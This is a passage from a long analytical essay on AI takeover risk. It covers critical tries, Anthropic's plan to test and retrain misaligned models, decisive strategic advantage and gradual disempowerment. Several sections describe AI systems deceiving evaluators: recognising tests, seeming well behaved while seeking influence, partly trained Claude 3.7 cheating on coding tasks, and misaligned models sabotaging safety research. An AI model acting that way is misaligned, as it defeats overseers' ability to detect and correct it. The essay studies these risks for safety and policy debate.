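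For AI, Yudkowsky mainly argues that safe experiments differ from the dangerous case. People can only experiment on systems too weak to kill everyone, and such a system, if it reasons correctly, will conclude that it could not win. A system that could win faces a different choice. Yudkowsky compares this to testing whether somebody can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The borrower's character may be the same in both cases, but they can still work out which sum is worth stealing.

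In the comments, Oliver Habryka collected earlier remarks by Christiano, Carlsmith and others, and argued that they had missed the point. He thought the question was whether people learn *enough*. If a painter asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent, it doesn't help to explain that selling paintings brings in money. Other commenters replied that Christiano and Carlsmith understood that some tries are critical, but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how much lessons from weaker systems would carry over. These commenters also said that Yudkowsky's post gave no way to measure this.

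Sam Marks, one of the researchers Habryka had quoted, described the risk as a series of rounds. At each level of capability there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. People can reduce it by studying weaker systems, strengthening the world's defences and using those systems for safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. The rounds end when a catastrophe occurs or when people hand the problem to AI systems that can deal with it properly.

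Some invented figures show how much depends on this disagreement. Suppose one large jump to very powerful AI would carry a 50% chance of permanent failure. If developers cover the same distance in ten equal steps and learn nothing on the way, each step carries a risk of about 6.7% and the total is still 50%, because small steps reduce the danger only if people learn or otherwise prepare between them. If the lessons from each step make the next a fifth less risky, the total falls to about 26%. If new problems appear faster than people can solve them, and each step is a fifth riskier than the one before, the total rises to about 86%.

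Small satellites offer some evidence that lessons carry over better when a new attempt closely resembles earlier ones. A former aerospace engineer wrote in the thread that, until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats, tiny satellites made from off-the-shelf parts, never made contact after launch or fell silent within days. The failure rate later dropped to around 20%. He attributed most of the improvement to a few serious companies launching many copies of one design, and to beginners buying parts that had already flown.

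A commenter from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, listed reasons why the dangerous AI system may not resemble earlier ones closely enough. Developers often combine several changes to a model that they have tested only separately or at small scale. A capable model may also recognise when it is in a test and behave differently. A large group of AI systems that does research for months will encounter ideas and arguments that no short test contained, some of which may change its goals.

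The same commenter gave odds, which are personal judgements. He put the chance of success at about two in three if there is only one critical try and the only problem is the usual human optimism. Two independent tries would lower it to 44%, and he expects more than one, because each generation of AI will help build the next. He also counted poor understanding of how AI works, secrecy, and competition between companies as further risks. He put the chance that companies lose control of their AI at 80 or 90% if they race one another as they now plan to. He thought the overall danger was lower, since governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

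Other people have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment makes no further progress. The safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job because he thought current methods would be enough. Transformer disagrees with them and argues that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. Dalrymple's figure isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures estimate, which concerns losing control during a race, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested asking safety staff at the leading companies how much of what they learn from one model helps with the next. Their answers would be useful, but staff can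 only compare models that have all been too weak to take over.

### A first try or a last one

Some critics object to the word "first". Companies have already built many fairly general AI systems, none of which could have disempowered humanity, and with incremental progress they will build many more before one can. On this view, the system that finally disempowers humanity would be the last try in a long series, and people would have evidence from all the earlier ones. Matthew, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, made a similar complaint. He wrote that if surviving a weak system counts as a first try, then the first try was GPT-2 in 2019. He also argued that if "one-shot" only means that extinction is irreversible, the phrase adds nothing, because every extinction is irreversible.

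Part of this dispute is about words. The hundredth general AI system could also be the first with a real chance of taking over, and if it succeeded, it would be the last that people built. Calling it the last try emphasizes the practice people have had, while calling it the first emphasizes that none of that practice involved a system that could take over.

Another commenter gave a more substantial answer to Matthew's complaint about irreversibility, defining a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Suppose an asteroid is on course for Earth, and people have time to launch a second mission if the first fails. They face a deadline, but the first mission isn't a critical try, because its failure uses up only some of the time they have left. A superintelligence that turned against its makers could stop them from trying again, however much time they had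 planned for.

The last-try objection refutes the idea that the first misaligned AI must be fatal, which Carlsmith doesn't believe either. It doesn't show that experience with earlier systems will be enough, because that depends on how well the lessons carry over to later ones.

### Catching and correcting misaligned systems

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way for developers to get more than one try at aligning a model. They would train the model, then examine it with many largely independent methods, including tools that inspect its internal workings and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. After release, they would keep monitoring the model and repeat the process if new warning signs appeared. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale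 when it found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

The plan depends on this process reaching a model with no warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and on such a model being very likely to be aligned. Anthropic says it isn't certain of either. One difficulty is that every round selects for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are aligned. How much this matters depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the tests catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and developers retrain until a model passes.

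- If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the one that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned.
- If one attempt in ten does, the chance is about 31%.
- If one in a hundred does, it is about 83%, and developers will typically have rejected around 16 models before that one.

A long run of failures is therefore evidence against the model that finally passes. Anthropic thinks that with enough good and varied tests, developers might repeat the process thousands of times without making the tests much weaker. With only two or three tests, even a handful of rounds could lead to failure. The example assumes that fixes make no difference to the next attempt. If developers find the real cause of a problem each time, later models are more likely to be aligned and the figures improve.

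The proposal covers early systems with roughly the abilities of a human expert. Anthropic expects the proposal's assumptions to start failing for systems substantially better than people at reasoning, which may find ways past the tests that nobody thought of. It hopes the early systems will be able to do much of the safety research by then. That would postpone the critical try until people have better tools. But if misaligned early systems passed the tests, they could sabotage the research people were relying on to make later systems safe, much as the software update cut Viking 1 off from repair.

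### A moment that nobody may notice

Developers who follow such a plan need to know when their systems have become too capable for it. Anthropic calls this "not trivial" to estimate, though it expects capability tests and warnings from earlier models to help. Carlsmith argues more broadly that people will not necessarily know when the first critical try is taking place.

An AI that could take control but chooses not to may look just like one that could not, so the first moment when takeover is possible might pass unnoticed. Whether an AI could take control also depends on things that no test of a single model can measure, such as the state of the world's cyber defences, the number of copies in use and what other AI systems would do. Tests of the model itself also have limits, as METR found when its tasks became unreliable beyond 16 hours. Getting through one such moment safely does not end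 the danger, because the next, more powerful system brings another.

Developers often defend a release by arguing that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Carlsmith says that relying on this claim is, in a sense, also a critical try, because safety depends on the claim being true. In a smooth takeoff, each model will be only slightly more capable than one the argument correctly covered, so a developer may well keep using the argument after it has become false. Safety would then depend on the model's motives, though the people who approved the release would still believe the model could not cause a catastrophe.

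## Can one project win a decisive lead when everyone improves smoothly?

People could also lose control to other people. A company or government whose AI does exactly as it is told might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from taking over, and Bostrom would call this a decisive strategic advantage too. Christiano expects smooth progress to prevent this because competitors will have AI nearly as good as the leader's. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project might still get far enough ahead to take over.

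### Thirty years of progress in three

He started from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, he thought, the newer ones would be limited only by their ammunition. He guessed that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier, though he admits he is no historian.

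If progress runs ten times as fast, thirty years of progress takes three years. At a hundred times the speed, it takes less than four months. Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly normal among technology companies. He put the chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world at 30% or more, but stressed that it might choose not to.

### Secrets and leaks

Kokotajlo built a toy model to answer the common argument that a project could outgrow the rest of the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. In the model, each project chooses whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and can use its own secrets plus everything public.

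Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader makes 50 discoveries a year and keeps them secret, its closest rival makes 20 and does the same, and everyone else publishes 80. The leader gains 130 discoveries a year and the rival 100, so the gap widens by 30 a year, even though the rival and everyone else together make twice as many discoveries as the leader.

Leaks narrow the gap between the leader and its rival. If the leader gains 30 ideas a year on the rival, and 30% of the gap leaks each year, the gap stops growing at 100 ideas, because 30 then leak each year. The rival takes a year to find 100 ideas, so the leader is a year ahead. If everyone innovated ten times as fast, the effect on the gap would depend on how much faster ideas leaked.

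| Speed of leaks, compared with before | Gap settles at | Time the rival needs to cover it | Worth at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 ideas | 1 year | 10 years |
| 3 times as fast | 333 ideas | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 10 times as fast | 100 ideas | 5 weeks | 1 year |

If leaks speed up as much as research does, the leader is no closer to dominance than before. Kokotajlo expected leaks to speed up only a little, because they depend on people, institutions and computer networks that would change much less than AI. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than one company. He wasn't confident about any of this, since AI might help spies or the people trying to catch them. One commenter added that a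 slower team might steal the leader's code but not have time to learn to use it well.

Hoarding also costs money. Kokotajlo thought a leader could live off investors or a parent company for about five years, as DeepMind had gone for years without a profit. Christiano objected that companies that sell their technology can spend the proceeds on more research. In a very fast-growing economy, a backer who could afford the leading project one year might not be able to a few years later. Kokotajlo conceded much of this, and suggested that a government could instead tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Another commenter pointed out a simpler solution, which is for a company to sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as developers of closed models now do.

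### The mistake

The gap takes time to reach the sizes in the table. On the day research speeds up, the gap is still 100 ideas, which the rival can now cover in five weeks instead of a year. Even if leaks get no faster, the leader is only about four months ahead after one year and six months ahead after two.

Kokotajlo himself identified this problem in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He wrote that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

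He compared two projects that hoard everything to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 10% of its new ideas from its own work and 90% from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars along. The distance then grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

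The size of the effect is easy to estimate. In the model, a project finds new ideas in proportion to the ideas it can already use. Let *f* be the share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself and keeps secret, and let research speed up by a factor *S*. As long as the gap is small compared with the total stock of ideas, it grows by a factor of about *S* to the power *f*. For a leader that starts three years ahead, this gives:

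| Share of new ideas found in-house and kept secret | Lead when research is 10 times as fast | Worth at the old pace | Lead when research is 100 times as fast | Worth at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 30 years | 3 years | 300 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 9 years | 4 months | 30 years |
| 30% | 7 months | 6 years | 6 weeks | 12 years |
| 10% | 4½ months | 4 years | 17 days | 5 years |

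A leader in the bottom row never gets close to the thirty-year lead that Kokotajlo considered decisive. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the 20th century.

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a takeoff that fast, and that such leads are reasonably common. He gave up the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping a lead for several years. A reader thought the error only changed the time margins. Kokotajlo agreed that a smooth takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but said his main argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread.

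He was still somewhat worried. He thought leaks would speed up less than AI progress, so a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. He also thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. But according to the table, that company would have to start with a lead of about seven and a half years for it to be worth thirty years when research is 100 times as fast, though a smaller lead might be enough.

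One project may be able to win a decisive lead, since small groups have often taken over large ones. Kokotajlo imagined a company gaining control of the US government through lobbying and activism rather than force, and he usually assumed that the company's own AI had taken control of the company first. Christiano disagreed with him about companies, but agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

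### What a lead can buy

Some commenters disputed the thirty-year rule itself. Kokotajlo had asked readers to imagine the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910 and conquering the world. One commenter replied that the Europe of 1910 could not supply enough fuel or steel of the right quality to keep Germany's tanks running. Kokotajlo thought Germany would conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganise within a year or two. The same commenter mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States suffered a political defeat despite an overwhelming technological advantage. Kokotajlo accepted the example but did not know what it implied for AI.

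Another commenter pointed out that the rule comes from countries that were already large. A project with a hundred-thousandth of the world's income must double its income about seventeen times to match the world's, and a thirty-year lead doesn't explain how it would do so. Kokotajlo, who said he had not checked the figures, answered that Hernán Cortés landed with an even smaller share of Mexico's income and ruled the country three years later. The example supports Kokotajlo's view that income is a poor measure of who can take over, but it suggests that a general lead in technology is a poor measure too.

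Sotala had already questioned general measures in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, where he considered what an AI would need to take control. An attacker has to succeed only once against defenders who have to succeed every time. If attack is easier than defence in some field, such as biological weapons, a fairly small edge there might be enough, even for an attacker only moderately good at production and logistics. The attacker would also have to keep functioning afterwards. An AI that relied on human-run power stations would gain little by destroying the society that operates them, which is the German fuel problem again. On this view, a developer could lack a decisive advantage despite a large average lead, or have one with only a slight lead.

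### How long leads last in 2026

The leading AI companies have models of similar capability. A September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Even that estimate may be too precise, because the plausible range for a single model's score typically spans about ten points.

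Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that a new model has taken first place 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks. These figures understate how long a company stays ahead, because a company can replace its own model at the top.

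The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, is longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months in an earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The four-month figure counts an open model as having caught up unless an older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, also found a gap of about six months, judging GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, roughly as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

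Cyber attack skills come closer to the narrow edge Sotala described, and there the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the gap between open and closed models shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also cautions that two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and that nobody knows whether open models will follow as quickly. In October, Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months.

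Epoch AI reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

By Kokotajlo's rule, a seven-month lead would equal a thirty-year lead during the Industrial Revolution if AI progress were about 50 times as fast. A seven-week lead would require progress about 200 times as fast, well beyond the range he considered. Nobody knows how to measure that speed, and the gap would probably shrink as progress accelerated, for the reason he found. The evidence therefore counts against any one company winning a decisive lead over its closest competitors soon. It counts less against a decisive lead between the United States and China, or by a company that keeps its best systems to itself. The share of its ideas that a company finds and keeps secret matters most in the model, and nobody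 has published a measurement of it.

### Keeping a lead or giving it up

A leading company can use its lead to be more cautious, but a seven-week lead allows at most seven weeks of extra testing before the closest competitor catches up, and the company can use those weeks only once. It also has to guess how long its lead is, because it can't see its competitors' unreleased systems.

A project can also share what it has, but publishing a model's weights is irreversible. AISI warns that users can then remove the safeguards and run the model where the developer can't monitor them. The months between a closed model and its open equivalent give cyber defenders time to prepare, if they can use the closed model first. Sharing makes it harder for one project to dominate, but that seems a weaker reason to publish a dangerous model now, when the leading companies are only weeks apart, than if one company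 were years ahead.

Kokotajlo hoped that a project that had aligned its AI might use a decisive lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects, rather than to take over. But the project might never realise it had such a lead. A commenter expected several AI systems to gain a decisive advantage at different times and not act on it because they were unsure, and Kokotajlo liked the idea.

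Whether a company hoards its ideas matters most at the start, while its lead still looks ordinary. Suppose a company that is three years ahead finds half of its new ideas in-house but publishes most of them, so that only a tenth of its new ideas stay secret. If it stops publishing straight away, its lead will be worth thirty years of research at the old pace by the time research is 100 times as fast. If it stops only when research is already ten times as fast, the lead will end up worth about twelve. The company can reverse its decision to hoard for years by publishing its secrets. Governments and competitors can't do that for it, and if it hoards well, they will have little reason to suspect that they need to.

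## If control is lost gradually, is there a last chance to act?

If a company manages to keep its ideas to itself, outsiders may lose the ability to stop it years before it does anything alarming. In 2020, Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* argued that people should plan around the point of no return, when those who want to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That point might come years before the world economy doubles in a four-year period, which is Christiano's marker of a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo was thinking partly of careers, because ten years of training are wasted if the chance to help disappears after eight.

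He gave three examples. In the first, a developer keeps a superhuman AI agent locked up because nobody knows how to align it, but competitors will soon build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Their systems might take years to conquer the world, but it is already too late to prevent it. In the second, modest AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians refuse to slow them down, while safety research falls further behind. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

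Only the example of the locked-up agent has anything like a specific date. Political opposition to restrictions would build up over years, and public debate would deteriorate just as gradually.

Readers objected that a point of no return also depends on what people can do about the outcome. Suppose a one-kilogram ball starts to fall and only a net can stop it. A net that can absorb 10 units of momentum can stop the ball until about one second into its fall, and a net twice as strong can stop it until about two seconds. So the deadline depends on the strength of the net. The deadline in the tipping model similarly depended on how far people could cut the pressure.

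Kokotajlo grants in his post that people might lose control gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. If so, a single date for the last chance to act is only an approximation. It is a good one if people lose most of their influence within a month, but if they lose it over twenty years, the date leaves out what a planner most needs to know, which is what still works today.

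### A decline that nobody agrees on

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a gradual loss of control. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage, was probably wrong, though a fast enough takeoff would look more like this picture.

He starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and persuading people is easier than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning widens this gap. For example, a city might judge its police software by the number of complaints, and the software might learn to lengthen the complaint form so that fewer people complain. If officials notice, shorten the form and start surveying residents, the software might then learn which reassuring messages improve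 the survey answers.

Christiano expects repairs like these to work for a while. As the systems become more complex, people can no longer work out the repairs themselves, so they give that job to software that also learns by trial and error and pursues something measurable. After that, the decline is very hard to reverse, because the software making the repairs has the same fault as the systems it repairs.

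He doubts that most people would ever agree that things had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a time, and intellectuals could reasonably argue over whether AI systems served worse purposes than the shareholders of ordinary companies. Voters might demand reform without knowing what to ask for. A state that slowed down alone would fall behind economically and militarily, so states would have to act together to stop the decline, while officials could still judge the systems for themselves. There could be a last chance to do this even if people didn't recognise it or agree on when it came.

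The second half of Christiano's story does have a climax. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence, and these would score well because doing so helps them get it. Testing for good behaviour might only teach them to seem well behaved. They would make themselves useful until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack left society unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. Good behaviour would then no longer help them gain influence, and the failures would spread. This resembles Carlsmith's short-term correlation advantage, in which many AI systems seek power at about the same time without coordinating.

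Small failures would probably come first, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. Christiano thought governments might not be able to respond seriously without a clear warning like this. But if companies and regulators became good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one. He saw little hope of withstanding the final failure without a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on machines. That effort would have to come before the crisis, when its benefits would be hardest to demonstrate.

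The climax might also be quiet. Military leaders might issue an order that is not carried out, then discover that their emergency measures rely on the same AI systems. They would learn only then that they had lost control, perhaps long before.

### Fragility and a trigger

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the final shock a larger role. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an "accumulative" view, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

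Her scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, riots follow, and distrust prevents governments from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

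The catastrophe in this scenario therefore has a date, but stopping that cyberattack might not help much. If society has become so fragile that one attack can destroy it, another shock could do the same a year later. The last chance to act would come earlier, while people could still rebuild society's resilience. Kasirzadeh believes there are critical thresholds in this process, but leaves their values to later research. She proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system.

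The weakest step in her argument is the inference that a collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic shows how a shock can reach every country, but countries recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that they could not recover from such a shock.

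Finance offers a better-documented example of hidden fragility. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Vredenburgh points out that banks reduced their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. A society that waits for an accident before acting on AI might likewise wait until it could no longer survive one. After the financial crisis, central banks began to rely more on stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants comparable tests of how vulnerable society is to AI, but nobody has developed them yet.

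Vredenburgh also explains why cautious officials might still miss the threshold. Suppose a regulator refuses any project with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and 200 companies each propose one with a 0.05% chance. The regulator approves them all, and the combined risk is nearly 10%, though no single approval looks like the mistake. The regulator could limit total risk instead, but Vredenburgh notes that the precautionary principle, the rule of avoiding policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, leaves open whether officials should judge choices singly or together. She doubts that politicians would take the longer view, given their record on climate change.

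### Systems that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without a triggering event or an AI that seeks power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need people to run. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work instead, workers stop being paid and companies have less reason to make what people want.

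Humans can lose control gradually without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to a faster competitor that does without it. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology regardless of what happened to its human believers.

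People may not feel the loss of control for some time, because their pay can rise even as their share of output falls. If output doubles from 100 to 200 while workers' share falls from 60% to 45%, their total pay rises from 60 to 90. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future, based on economists' simulations, in which wages rise at first and collapse before AI can do every task. In that case, workers would have the strongest reason to protest when their labour was already losing its value as a bargaining tool.

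Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. If AI takes most jobs, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues support redistribution anyway, along with mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and limits on the assets that AI systems can own. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them, and countries that adopt it alone may fall behind.

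*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places most of the remedies after AI's release, in managing how society adopts it and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs. This differs from relying on a developer to hold back one dangerous model. In a gradual loss of control, each model might do exactly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, though they think people can still intervene. They leave open where the thresholds lie. They quote the safety researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of that risk in the 2030s. This is his personal judgement, and their argument about institutions doesn't depend on it.

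### When each remedy runs out

States show the process most clearly because they need citizens for several things. Kulveit and colleagues discuss tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. Oil-rich states get much of their income without taxing their people, and political scientists have found that these states can be less responsive to their citizens. But even an oil state needs soldiers and police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

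Consider an invented country where citizens' work and spending provide all of the government's revenue at the start. AI companies' share of that revenue then rises by five percentage points every year, and machines replace soldiers and police officers at the same pace. Assume three things about the country:

- Voters will accept a loss of up to a tenth of public revenue in order to restrict AI.
- The government gives in to a general strike only if the strike cuts off at least half of its revenue.
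- The government needs three-quarters of its security forces to keep order against the public's will.

| What citizens could do | Why it stops working | Works until |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the country's use of AI | It would cost half of what AI companies pay, which by then is more than a tenth of all revenue | Year 4 |
| Hold a general strike | AI companies pay more than half of the revenue | Year 10 |
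| Rely on half of all soldiers and police officers to refuse orders | Machines and the remaining staff make up three-quarters of the forces | Year 10 |
| Rely on every soldier and police officer to refuse orders | Machines alone make up three-quarters of the forces | Year 15 |

Elections might continue throughout, but after year 15 a government that lost one could stay in office if it wished. It is harder to say when lawsuits would stop protecting citizens. They do so as long as people can understand the law and judges can enforce it, and AI systems that draft ever more complicated rules might erode that protection without any formal change.

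Each remedy therefore has its own last chance. A campaigner who wants to restrict AI has four years to act, a trade union has ten, and anyone who trusts the army to side with the public has fifteen. None of these deadlines would stand out at the time, because AI's share rises by five points every year. The deadlines depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, if voters would accept losing a fifth of public revenue, they could halve the use of AI until year 8.

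Paying everyone an income out of taxes on AI companies would not change any date in the table. It might even weaken strikes, because the government could stop paying people who took part. A law that limited machines to half of the security forces would do more, since a mass refusal of orders would then always work. In year 2, when machines make up a tenth of the forces, the government would give up almost nothing by passing it. In year 14 the government would have to replace a fifth of its forces with untrained recruits, while rival countries might have no such limit.

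The example assumes that institutions only respond to power. Norway produces a lot of oil but remains a strong democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions and taxes on citizens were well established before the oil money arrived. This suggests that a state can keep serving people it needs less if the right institutions come first. But Norway doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens at all.

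### People who fight back

The example of the invented country also assumes that people watch AI's share rise for fifteen years and do nothing to stop it. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, similarly criticizes the work of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his co-authors. He says both accounts include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out resistance, conflict and reversal. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are adopting AI in different ways.

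His evidence is partly historical. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks the skilled professionals threatened by AI may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects some people to side with AI because their jobs depend on the industry or they have grown attached to AI companions, so the conflict could set one part of the public against another.

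Jedlička overstates the charge. Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising danger includes temporary recoveries, and she asks when stabilising forces would stop containing a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, mutinies and revolutions, and explain why AI could make each less effective. But they mostly treat resistance as something that fades, and do not explore what would happen if it succeeded. The history shows that people are likely to resist, but it gives much weaker grounds for expecting them to win. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

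His more interesting claim is that resistance could produce sudden turns even if AI itself improved smoothly. He defines a "social singularity" as an abrupt change in society that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough. The change is strong enough to redirect how they develop or govern AI. A bank run works similarly, because a sound bank can fail if enough depositors believe it will.

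A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, which Jedlička cites, shows how abrupt this can be. Suppose that in a crowd of a hundred people, one will protest alone, another will join once one person has started, another once two have, and so on up to the last, who waits for ninety-nine. All of them end up protesting. But if the person who was waiting for one other protester waits for two instead, nobody joins the first. Two almost identical societies could react to the same gradual loss of jobs in completely different ways, and an opinion poll would hardly distinguish them.

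Such an uprising could create a decision point in a gradual takeoff. Nobody controls the crowd, but the government has to choose between concessions and force. In the invented country, a general strike in year 8 might win a law that stops AI's share at 40%, which would keep the later remedies available. If the government crushes the strike, it has a reason to replace disloyal officers with machines sooner. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power for decades or permanently. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and the worked example suggests that a long delay would make the unrest less likely to succeed.

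### Slow enough to correct

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect the process to be slow enough for people to keep correcting it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as a technology like electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025), though they stress that "normal" does not mean its effects will be small. In his slides for the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and predicts that work will change a great deal without disappearing.

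The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* distinguishes a new AI ability from its effect on the economy. It lists "speed limits" between the two, since companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. If these limits halved the pace in the invented country, to two and a half points a year, every date in the table would come twice as late. Voters would have eight years to restrict AI, and soldiers could still stop the government in year 30.

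Separately from its case for slow adoption, *AI as Normal Technology* argues that society can withstand the misuse of AI by investing in resilience, meaning defences spread across many institutions. Trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, by contrast, relies on a single chokepoint and fails if that chokepoint does. The paper presents resilience mainly as an answer to catastrophes. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends it to more diffuse harms and asks policymakers to respond quickly to effects that nobody can predict.

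Kulveit and colleagues disagree with them here. Quick responses require legislatures, courts and regulators that still answer to the public, and these institutions might weaken as the state needs its citizens less. Slow adoption gives the institutions more time, but they would also have to use AI in ways that kept people able to overrule it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that effects may arrive gradually only at first. A country could have many chances to correct course in the early years and far fewer later, especially if AI systems took over the slow work of building products and reorganising companies.

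Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if policymakers fail to invest heavily in resilience now, they will later have to take extraordinary measures, such as trying to stop the spread of AI, that would be more burdensome and less effective.

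## What does political science know about critical junctures, and does it apply to AI?

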